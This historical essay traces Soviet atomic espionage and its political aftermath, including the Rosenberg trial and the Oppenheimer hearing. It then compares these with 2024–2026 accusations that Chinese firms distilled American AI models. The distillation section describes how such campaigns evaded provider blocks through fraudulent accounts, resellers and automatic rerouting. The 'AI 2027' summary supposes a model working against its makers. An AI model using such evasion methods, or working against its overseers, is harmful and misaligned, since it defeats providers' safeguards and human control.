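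But the cost of the fighting explains only part of the spending. Truman said in December that he also wanted forces ready for action elsewhere in the world. After the armistice of July 1953, spending stayed high, partly because of the broader fear of Soviet power that Nitze's group had set out, including fear of Soviet atomic bombs. In fiscal 1956 the United States still spent $42.5 billion on defence, or 10 per cent of GDP, twice the 1950 share. Without the war, the hydrogen bomb programme and the atomic stockpile would still have grown, but a large conventional build-up would have been much less likely, since Truman had shown little willingness to pay for one.

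### Stalin's decision on Korea

The Soviet bomb contributed more to American rearmament if it also helped cause the Korean War. Burr thinks it did, because it "emboldened" Stalin to support the North Korean leader Kim Il-sung's plan to invade the South. Burr quotes Evgueni Bajanov, who studied Soviet records of the war and wrote that Stalin "was now more confident of the Communist bloc's strength". Burr also cites the historian Vladislav Zubok, but Zubok relies on Bajanov for this point, so he is not an independent source.

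The bloc had grown stronger in other ways. The Chinese communists won their civil war in 1949 and signed an alliance with the Soviet Union in February 1950. American troops had left South Korea in mid-1949, and in January 1950 Acheson publicly described an American defense line in Asia that excluded the country.

The timing suggests that the bomb alone did not persuade Stalin to support an attack. On 24 September 1949, nearly four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership told Kim not to attack. At the end of January 1950, Stalin first let Kim know that he was ready to help. The main changes since September had been in China and in American policy. In May Stalin told Mao Zedong that he had agreed because of the "changed international situation", which could include the bomb but does not mention it.

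The best direct evidence is a Soviet summary of Stalin's talks with Kim in Moscow that April, which Bajanov quoted in later work. According to it, Stalin said the Americans were reluctant to intervene and that the Soviet bomb reinforced their reluctance, but he said more about the communist victory in China. The summary makes it likely that the bomb added to his confidence, though he may also have mentioned it to reassure Kim. It does not show that he would have refused Kim without the bomb. He had at most about five atomic bombs when the war began, against roughly 300 American ones, and he took care to keep Soviet ground troops out of the fighting.

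Stalin had several reasons to approve the invasion of South Korea besides the Soviet bomb, and the evidence does not show that the bomb was decisive. If it was, the spies share some responsibility for the war, as the judge claimed when he sentenced the Rosenbergs in 1951. Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union one to three years, so without it the first test would probably have come between August 1950 and August 1952, after the invasion.

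## The Rosenberg case and the politics of internal security, 1950 to 1954

When Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death on 5 April 1951, he told them that their crime had helped cause the Korean War. Neither had worked on the atomic bomb. The FBI had identified them through a series of confessions that began with Klaus Fuchs's.

### From Fuchs to the Rosenbergs

Fuchs's confession led the FBI to his courier, the Philadelphia chemist Harry Gold, whom agents arrested on 22 May 1950. Gold also confessed, and from 1 June he told them about a soldier from Los Alamos he had met in Albuquerque in June 1945 and paid about $500 for information. Gold's description fitted David Greenglass, the Army machinist. Greenglass confessed on 15 June and implicated his wife, Ruth, and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer married to Greenglass's sister Ethel.

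The decrypted Soviet cables pointed to the same people. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), an official collection of documents on the decryption programme, reports that an FBI agent had suspected since February that a source code-named "Calibre" was an enlisted man at Los Alamos. By late June the FBI had matched another code name, "Liberal", to Julius.

Agents arrested Julius on 17 July, but he refused to talk. Two days later the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, suggested to the Attorney General that proceeding against Ethel "might serve as a lever", according to *The Rosenberg Trial* (Kobrick, 2013), a history for the federal courts. The FBI had little evidence against her but arrested her on 11 August, just after she appeared before a grand jury. A week later it arrested Morton Sobell, an engineer who had been at college with Julius.

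### The charge and the trial

Prosecutors charged the three with conspiracy to commit espionage under the Espionage Act of 1917. They had to prove that the conspirators had agreed to pass defence information to a foreign country for its advantage, and that at least one of them had acted to carry out the plan. They did not have to prove that any secret had reached the Soviet Union, or that the Soviet Union was an enemy. Unlike the British law that had limited Fuchs's sentence, the American law allowed the death penalty for wartime espionage on behalf of any foreign country, including an ally.

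The trial opened in New York on 6 March 1951. Only the Greenglasses' testimony linked the Rosenbergs to espionage. Ruth said that the Rosenbergs had asked her in November 1944 to recruit David. David said that he had given Julius sketches of lens moulds in January 1945, and that Julius had introduced him to a Russian who questioned him about his work. They also testified that Julius had given Ruth half of a torn Jell-O box, and that Gold brought the other half to Albuquerque that June and said, "I come from Julius." Gold confirmed their account of the visit.

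In his most damaging testimony, David said that in September 1945 he had given Julius several pages of notes and sketches on the bomb itself. Emanuel Bloch, Julius's lawyer, asked the judge to impound the prosecution's replicas of the sketches and to clear the court while David explained them. Bloch wanted to show that his clients cared about national security. Many observers thought he had instead convinced the jury that the papers contained the secret of the atomic bomb.

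Both Greenglasses testified that Ethel had typed up these notes. There was little other evidence against her beyond Ruth's account of the conversation in November 1944, and the prosecutor emphasized the typing in his closing speech. The testimony about it was almost certainly false. Neither of the Greenglasses had mentioned typing in their confessions or to the grand jury. Ruth first described it shortly before the trial, when she still feared prosecution, and David backed her up. In 2001 he admitted that he had lied to protect Ruth.

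The Rosenbergs denied everything but refused to say whether they were Communists. The jury convicted all three defendants on 29 March. The appeals court later accepted that the convictions could not stand without David's testimony but held that only a jury could decide whether to believe him.

### The death sentences

Kaufman privately consulted the prosecutors, other judges and Justice Department officials about the sentences, though he said in court that he had not asked the prosecutors for a recommendation. Judge Jerome Frank, who later wrote the appeals court's opinion upholding the convictions, advised him against the death penalty. Hoover recommended sparing Ethel. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with the codebreakers, wrote in his memoirs that no senior bureau official connected with the case wanted her to die. The Daily Beast's *Could Secret Cables Have Saved Ethel Rosenberg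 From the Electric Chair* quotes his reasons: he thought she had acted under her husband's direction, and that the public would sympathise with a mother of two boys. Kaufman sentenced both Rosenbergs to death, Sobell to thirty years in prison and David Greenglass to fifteen.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed a judge to impose death for passing atomic secrets only if the jury recommended it, and Kaufman's jury had made no recommendation. Justice William Douglas of the Supreme Court thought the point serious enough for the lower courts to consider, and on 17 June 1953 he postponed the executions. The full court returned from its summer recess and overruled him by six votes to three on 19 June. The Rosenbergs died in the electric chair that evening.

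The death sentences damaged the American reputation abroad, especially in France, where newspapers across the political spectrum had opposed them. The American ambassador in Paris had warned President Eisenhower that most of the French people who thought the couple guilty still considered the death penalty unjustified.

### Whether the crime helped cause the Korean War

Kaufman told the Rosenbergs that they had put the bomb into Russian hands years before scientists expected, and that this "has already caused, in my opinion, the Communist aggression in Korea". This would be true only if Greenglass's information had brought the Soviet test forward and the bomb had persuaded Stalin to support the invasion.

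Greenglass could have known only a small part of what the Soviets needed. He had worked on the lens moulds but could not supply the mathematics behind them. The Rosenbergs' lawyers later submitted statements from physicists who doubted he could have reproduced the sketches from memory. Since Fuchs and Theodore Hall had both described implosion, Greenglass was at most a third source for part of the design. Anything he passed on that September would have reached Moscow after Fuchs's description of the whole bomb.

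Notes from Soviet intelligence files, published in 2009, show that Julius had also recruited Russell McNutt, an engineer who supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. The plans could not have helped with Joe-1, which was a plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union would therefore very probably have tested it at about the same time without the Rosenbergs.

The link between the bomb and the invasion is also weak, since Stalin had other reasons to approve the invasion. If any spies shared responsibility for the war, they were Fuchs and Hall. Kaufman could not have known what Stalin had told Kim Il-sung, but he did know that Fuchs, a physicist, had given the Soviets far more than Greenglass could have, because Gold had testified in Kaufman's courtroom about meeting Fuchs.

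### How secrecy shaped the prosecutions

The Army shared its decrypted cables with the FBI on the condition that nobody would ever disclose them or use them as evidence. Hatch (2022), in an account of Venona, compares the cables to "starter kits" for investigations that had to find other evidence. The difficulty of prosecuting without the cables was clear from the first arrest based on one, that of the Justice Department analyst Judith Coplon in March 1949. Lamphere could tell the court only that a reliable "confidential informant" had prompted the suspicion. The appeals courts overturned both of her convictions.

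The outcome of the atomic cases therefore depended heavily on who confessed, and much less on what each person had given away.

| Person | Part in the spying | Response to investigators | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Gave the design of the plutonium bomb | Confessed | Fourteen-year sentence |
| Theodore Hall | Gave the implosion concept and further papers | Denied it | No charge |
| Harry Gold | Carried material from Fuchs and Greenglass | Confessed and testified | Thirty-year sentence |
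| David Greenglass | Gave sketches of lens moulds | Confessed and testified | Fifteen-year sentence |
| Ruth Greenglass | Recruited her husband and carried information | Confessed and testified | No charge |
| Julius Rosenberg | Ran a spy ring and recruited the Greenglasses | Denied it | Execution |
| Ethel Rosenberg | Knew of the spying and supported recruiting Ruth | Denied it | Execution |

Hall and the Rosenbergs denied spying, but the Greenglasses were willing to testify against the Rosenbergs. The only comparable witness against Hall would have been his friend Saville Sax, who admitted nothing when the FBI questioned both men in March 1951. Without Sax's testimony or the cables, prosecutors had almost no evidence against Hall to present to a jury.

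The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* offers a different explanation. Hall's brother Edward was an Air Force officer who designed rocket engines, and charging Theodore would have ended Edward's career. FBI files show that Hoover told the Air Force about the brothers in January 1951 and had to wait eleven weeks for permission to interview Edward. The Air Force promoted Edward soon afterwards. The article adds that prosecutors could have charged Theodore with lying to the FBI, or threatened his wife as they had threatened Ethel. The Air Force may have had its own reasons to welcome the lack of a case, but no known document shows it asking the FBI to leave Theodore alone, and prosecutors would still have needed evidence that he had spied to prove that he had lied.

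At least one other spy at Los Alamos escaped prosecution. *Project SOLO and Seborers* identifies him as Oscar Seborer, who defected to the Soviet bloc in 1952. The FBI knew of his defection by 1955, but his name stayed secret in its files for decades.

The secrecy did little to hide Venona from Moscow. William Weisband, a linguist who spied for the Soviets, had worked alongside the codebreakers since 1945, and from autumn 1949 the British liaison officer Kim Philby, another Soviet agent, regularly received the translations. Benson and Warner accept that the secrecy had "a political and social price", because Americans had to argue about Soviet espionage without reliable evidence. People who suspected that some spies were still free could not prove it, and people who thought the government was persecuting innocent Communists could not see the evidence against Julius. The two editors still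 consider the secrecy understandable, since the United States was fighting in Korea and its intelligence chiefs did not want to give up any advantage in codebreaking.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who led a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, was less forgiving. According to *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* in Issues in Science and Technology, he argued that publishing the evidence would have shown that Soviet espionage was real but limited, and would have spared the country much of the conflict that Senator Joseph McCarthy led. This is plausible, but publication could also have made that conflict worse. The cables supported charges of spying against Roosevelt administration officials whom Truman had publicly defended. Most of the cables dated from the war, so they could not have reassured anyone about how many spies remained in 1950.

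### What later releases show about each Rosenberg

The government released its first 49 decrypted messages in July 1995, forty-two years after the executions. By the following year it had released about 2,900. The messages settled the argument over whether Julius was a spy, and even his sons, Michael and Robert Meeropol, now accept that he was. In September 1944, Soviet officers in New York reported that he had recommended Ruth Greenglass for recruitment, according to the translation by the National Security Agency (NSA), which succeeded the codebreakers' organisation.

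*Declassified US Memo on Ethel Rosenberg Confirms She Was No Spy*, by Julius's sons (Meeropol and Meeropol), argues that his espionage was military and industrial rather than atomic. It cites a December 1944 cable that mentions his "ignorance" of the bomb project. But in the same cable Julius gave this ignorance as the reason a Soviet officer should question David Greenglass in person. The cable suggests that Julius knew little physics, but it also confirms that he was helping to arrange atomic espionage, and it fits David's testimony that he met a Russian the next month.

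Other parts of the trial evidence remain in dispute. The writer Walter Schneir concluded that the September 1945 meeting never took place, because Soviet documents show that the sketches arrived three months later. He thought the Greenglasses, not the Rosenbergs, had passed them on, according to The Nation's *Rosenberg Variations*. Hudson Institute's *Rosenbergs Redux* replies that David's wartime letters contradict Julius's sworn claim to have known nothing of the bomb project before Hiroshima. Both objections may be right, since Julius could have recruited David and lied about it even if the Greenglasses invented the September meeting.

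Only two of the decrypted cables mention Ethel. In the first, from September 1944, she and her husband recommended Ruth as an "intelligent and clever girl". In the second, sent that November, Soviet officers described her as a Communist who knew about her husband's work, and added, "In view of delicate health does not work" (NSA translation). They never gave her a code name. Nothing in either cable suggests that she typed notes or handled documents.

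The codebreaker Meredith Gardner had to decide whether "does not work" meant that Ethel had no job or that she did not spy. In a memorandum dated 22 August 1950, eleven days after her arrest, he concluded that she knew what Julius was doing but, because of her poor health, "did not engage in the work herself". The NSA released the memorandum to her sons in 2024. They regard it as proof that she was not a spy, and say that Lamphere passed it to Hoover before the trial. They asked President Joe Biden to declare her conviction wrongful, but he left office in January 2025 without doing so.

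The memorandum interprets a cable that had been public since 1995, so it is better evidence of what the government believed than of what Ethel did. *Despite Fresh Evidence, Ethel Rosenberg Is Still Guilty* (Klehr and Kramer, 2024) argues that other American and Soviet records fully justify her conviction, though not her execution. Klehr told the Associated Press that Ethel had conspired to commit espionage even if she never spied herself (ABC News, *Declassified memo from US codebreaker sheds light on Ethel Rosenberg's Cold War spy case*).

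Klehr is right that the law of conspiracy does not require every member to handle secrets, and that recommending Ruth could count as taking part. But the jury convicted Ethel after hearing that she had typed up atomic secrets, not on the evidence of the cables, and Kaufman called her "a full-fledged partner" when he sentenced her to death. David had told the grand jury in secret that he had never spoken to his sister about spying. If the jurors had known this, they might well have acquitted her, whatever the Soviet records now show.

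### McCarthy and the loyalty campaign

When Julius was arrested, the government had been checking the loyalty of all its employees for more than three years. The Canadian government's report on Igor Gouzenko's documents, published in July 1946, had helped create pressure for these checks by confirming that Soviet wartime espionage was real. In that year's congressional elections, Republicans accused the Democrats of ignoring Communist infiltration and won control of Congress. Truman hoped to head off harsher measures, and in March 1947 he ordered every federal agency to set up a loyalty board. Membership in any group that the Attorney General considered subversive could count against an employee.

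The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, found that the FBI had begun domestic surveillance programmes even earlier, before the Second World War, and continued them after it. In 1948 federal prosecutors charged eleven leaders of the American Communist Party with conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. That summer the former Soviet agent Whittaker Chambers accused Alger Hiss, once a senior State Department official, of secretly being a Communist. A jury convicted Hiss of perjury on 21 January 1950.

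McCarthy spoke in Wheeling, West Virginia, on 9 February, six days after the news about Fuchs and less than three weeks after Hiss's conviction. He claimed to have a list of Communists in the State Department. Reporters heard him say 205, but he later gave the number as 57. His charge had little to do with atomic espionage. In the version he put in the Congressional Record, he called officials who shaped American policy for the enemy's benefit far more sinister than spies who stole the blueprints of a weapon. He dwelt on Hiss and the Communist victory in China. McCarthy could have made the same speech without the Fuchs case, though the case made infiltration easier to believe in.

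A Senate subcommittee under Millard Tydings called Joseph McCarthy's charges "a fraud and a hoax" in July 1950. By then the Korean War had begun, and the FBI had arrested Gold, Greenglass and Julius Rosenberg within two months. That September Congress passed the Internal Security Act over Truman's veto. The law required Communist organisations to register with the government and allowed it to detain potential spies and saboteurs in an emergency. The registration scheme predated the war and the arrests, and came largely from a bill that the House had passed in 1948 but the Senate had not. The war and the arrests probably explain why Congress acted in 1950 and by such large majorities.

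The loyalty checks also became stricter. From 1951, agencies could dismiss an employee over a "reasonable doubt" about his loyalty, without having to find him disloyal. In April 1953 Eisenhower replaced the loyalty test with a broader test of whether an employee was a security risk, and told agencies to re-examine employees whose files already contained damaging information.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

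J. Robert Oppenheimer had such a file. His wife, his brother and several friends had belonged to the Communist Party, and the Army knew this when he ran Los Alamos. The AEC reviewed the file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. In November 1953 William Borden, Senator McMahon's former staff director, wrote to Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent.

Borden mostly reinterpreted old information. He treated Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb as a sign of Soviet direction. He also noted that Fuchs had told investigators about a Soviet agent at Berkeley in 1942 or earlier, when Oppenheimer was teaching there. This was the clearest link between the spy cases and the action against Oppenheimer, but it was weak because nothing identified him as the agent. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and now chaired the AEC, suspended Oppenheimer's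 clearance in December.

A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Most of the charges concerned Communist associations, but the last concerned the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller testified that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and trusted more. The board agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets, yet recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about future work, and thought that his lack of enthusiasm had discouraged other scientists. They gave too little weight to the lack of a workable design before 1951. When one emerged that year, Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers supported it.

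The AEC upheld the board's recommendation against Oppenheimer on 29 June by four votes to one. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb had counted with the board and probably did much to bring the case about, but the AEC majority said it was not holding his advice on the bomb against him. It relied instead on his associations and on "defects" in his character, above all his lies to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviets. Henry Smyth, who had voted with Lilienthal against the weapon in 1949, was the only dissenter.

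In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the ruling. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and run an unfair process. For example, the FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the AEC's counsel had used secret documents that the defence could not see.

### Qian Xuesen

The United States also lost one of its leading rocket scientists because of the loyalty campaign. Qian Xuesen had come from China in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers. In June 1950, the month of Greenglass's confession, the government withdrew his clearance because the FBI believed he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, and nobody produced evidence that he had spied.

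Unable to continue his work, Qian decided to return to China. Officials then stopped him from leaving, seized his papers and detained him for two weeks. In 1951 the immigration service ordered his deportation, but the government kept him in the country until his knowledge of secret work was out of date. It let him go in 1955, during talks with China about the release of captured Americans. Dan Kimball, who as Under Secretary of the Navy had tried to keep Qian in the United States, later called his treatment the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

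Qian took charge of China's new missile institute in 1956, and ten years later China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Soviet missiles and advisers also helped the programme until 1960, so he was not the only reason for its success. He might eventually have returned to China even if he had kept his clearance, but he had applied for American citizenship in 1949. The case against him rested on his alleged party membership more than a decade earlier, and the FBI could have brought it without Fuchs or the Rosenbergs.

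## Public accusations of AI model theft, 2024 to December 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American AI models on an industrial scale. Members of Congress call this theft. The agencies described distillation, which copies a model less completely than taking its weights would. They did not accuse anyone of taking weights or claim that the Chinese government had ordered the copying.

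### How distillation differs from stealing weights

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of prompts, collects the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then adjusts its own model's weights to make answers like the good ones more probable. The most useful answers include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer, because the weaker model can then learn the method as well as the result.

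In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called distillation legitimate and widely used. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects when competitors distil Claude through false accounts and against its terms of service.

A company that distils Claude does not obtain Claude's weights. It needs its own trained model to start from, and chips to train it further. That model learns only from Claude's answers to the questions the company asks, and the company has to repeat the process when Anthropic releases a better model. Anthropic can also detect the traffic and block it. A thief who copied the weights would have the complete model at once, and Anthropic could not take it back.

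### The accusations of early 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill" its models and those of other American companies, according to Defense One (2026). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had become famous a year earlier for the low reported cost of its R1 model. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might not have stood out. Fortune (2026) questioned where illicit copying ended and standard industry practice began.

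The White House made its own accusation on 23 April. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported on a memo by Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's chief science adviser. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, but he named no companies. The Next Web reported that the government would share intelligence with American AI companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

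Some of the press made this sound like a break-in. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreigners "cracking into" American networks to extract AI models. Kratsios, however, had described people sending prompts through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and said the resulting copies lacked the full capabilities of the originals. A reader of the Examiner article could easily have believed that China already had the models themselves.

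### The September advisory

The agencies gave much more detail in their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Stan summarised the allegations company by company in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

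| Company | Alleged period | American models copied | Alleged purpose or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Improving the Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Improving M2 |
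| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Improving Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 | Billions of tokens |

According to the agencies, the companies got around American restrictions on users in China through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. They also monitored answer quality for signs of countermeasures. One countermeasure the agencies recommended was to make the answers to suspected distillers subtly worse.

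The agencies wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and awareness is much less than direction. Fuchs had reported to Soviet intelligence officers, whereas the advisory describes companies copying their competitors while their government probably knew.

The evidence for some of the agencies' other claims is weak. They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was "the core" of the companies' development strategy. But DeepSeek wrote in its V3 technical report that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so a few billion tokens from American models would be a very small share. The agencies may still be right, because a small amount of good reasoning data can improve a model a great deal, but the number of tokens does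 not prove it. They also called DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in the same report that the figure covered only the final training run.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies dated DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of its targets includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, before either model came out. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so distilling it did not require a false account. These problems make the advisory less reliable on details, but they do not refute its main accusation. That accusation agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI had reported, although both compete with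 the companies they accused.

### China's replies

Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered the next day that Chinese AI was the result of "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and urged the United States to stop making smears, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, but also defended distillation as a neutral and common technique and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

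Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the foreign ministry had not answered any of the allegations against particular companies, and that the companies were not known to have answered them either. The commerce ministry's argument that everyone distils is easier to defend than a claim of complete self-reliance, but it doesn't address the false accounts.

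The ministry also accused the United States of double standards. Media organisations and artists are suing American AI companies, alleging that the companies trained models on their work without permission or payment (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The lawsuits make the companies less sympathetic as victims but have no bearing on whether the distillation took place.

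### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

The advisory, the White House memo and the companies' statements all concern models' outputs, and none of the accusations amounts to a confirmed state theft of weights. In the closest criminal case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage in January 2026. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, but the charges did not concern a frontier model's weights.

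Hackers working for the Chinese state have broken into sensitive American systems. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains used by contractors for a firm whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the same group had broken into Energy Department laboratories in September 2024. The case suggests that China has people who could try to steal AI weights, but not that they have succeeded.

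A theft could also have happened without the public knowing. Fuchs was arrested more than four and a half years after he described the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviets, and the government then kept the decrypted cable that had exposed him secret for decades to protect its source. Officials who discovered a theft of weights might keep quiet for the same reason. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models with a classified annex, so the government has at least some information on the subject that it has not made public.

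### What followed the advisory

The government's main tool against foreign technology companies is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names firms that cannot receive American technology without a licence. In June, Commerce held off on adding DeepSeek while Washington weighed the risks to trade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Commerce had listed no one over distillation by mid-October.

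Two of the six companies were already under restrictions. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was on the Entity List. The Pentagon had added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June, three months before the advisory, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

In late November Commerce added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, but over the risk that they would divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The best known was Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A week earlier Trump had suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect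 access* (2026). The same caution may explain why the six companies faced no new sanctions.

A Commerce rule in force since 19 November could have a larger effect. It requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre, even one outside China, that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Commerce presented the rule as closing a loophole in its chip controls, not as an answer to distillation. China's commerce ministry again warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

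Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule abolished an export classification for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created the classification in January 2025, and the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, so the practical change was small. Export licences would not have stopped a spy either. But the government removed this control on weights only ten weeks after accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying.

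Members of Congress proposed several laws. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April, would require a public list of the organisations responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The AI Cyber Defense Act, announced in October, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance against distillation. Zhou describes two other proposals to stop the purchase of Chinese models, one covering the whole federal government and the other covering the Defense Department. The Defense Department proposal would also apply to models distilled from Chinese ones. None of these proposals would require American companies to protect their weights better.

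The companies' own defences seem to have worked faster. In October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the reasoning text a distiller could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. By November Z.AI had missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot AI expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. If these accounts are right, the Chinese companies depended on continued access to American models and chips; better safeguards on Claude would not have delayed a company that already had Claude's weights.

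The political language became stronger. The agencies had written only that the Chinese government was likely aware, but in November the chairmen of the two House committees wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap".

### The calls to slow development down

The advisory came out while Americans were arguing over whether to slow AI development. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

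Trump responded in mid-September by announcing a new agency called AI Force, according to Lee. On 29 September he and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed binding rules that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

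Opponents of a voluntary slowdown feared that it would help China. The accusations of copying strengthened their case, because a rival that can copy cheaply stays close behind. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that the American lead was six to twelve months. He thought that China was content to follow at 5 to 10 per cent of the cost until the American market faltered, and would then spend heavily and overtake. On that view, a slowdown could give China the chance to overtake. The two House committees argued that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

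Others used the same rivalry as a reason to stop the copying and use the time gained to work on safety. Harrigan's co-sponsor, George Whitesides, said that every month without such theft was "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". Hansen (2026) made the same argument for the Model Theft Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic had already cited distillation in July when it urged tighter export controls. A longer lead would make Amodei's proposal easier to accept. A single two-to-three-month wait would use up between a sixth and a half of Harrigan's estimated lead.

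Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Bessent was not arguing for a slowdown, but if he was right, slower American progress would also slow China, which would greatly weaken the main objection to a slowdown. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that Chinese companies depend on distillation to some extent. But Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and said that it matched models about three to four times its size.

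### The theft in "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that forecasts how governments would react to a theft of AI weights. The reactions it describes are guesses, not evidence of what would happen.

In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's best model in February 2027. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President authorises cyberattacks on China's leading AI developer, but they do little damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

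Later that year, American officials see evidence that a newer model is working against its makers, and they have to decide whether to slow down. Those who want to continue point out that China is only about two months behind. The scenario has two endings. In one the officials slow down, and in the other they keep racing.

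## What a thief gains: bomb designs and model weights compared

After obtaining the design of the Nagasaki bomb, the Soviet Union took four years to test a copy, mainly because it first had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A state that stole the weights of a frontier model would have nothing comparable to build. If it had suitable chips, it could probably get the model running within days or weeks. But the model would become outdated much faster than the bomb did.

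### A design and a finished product

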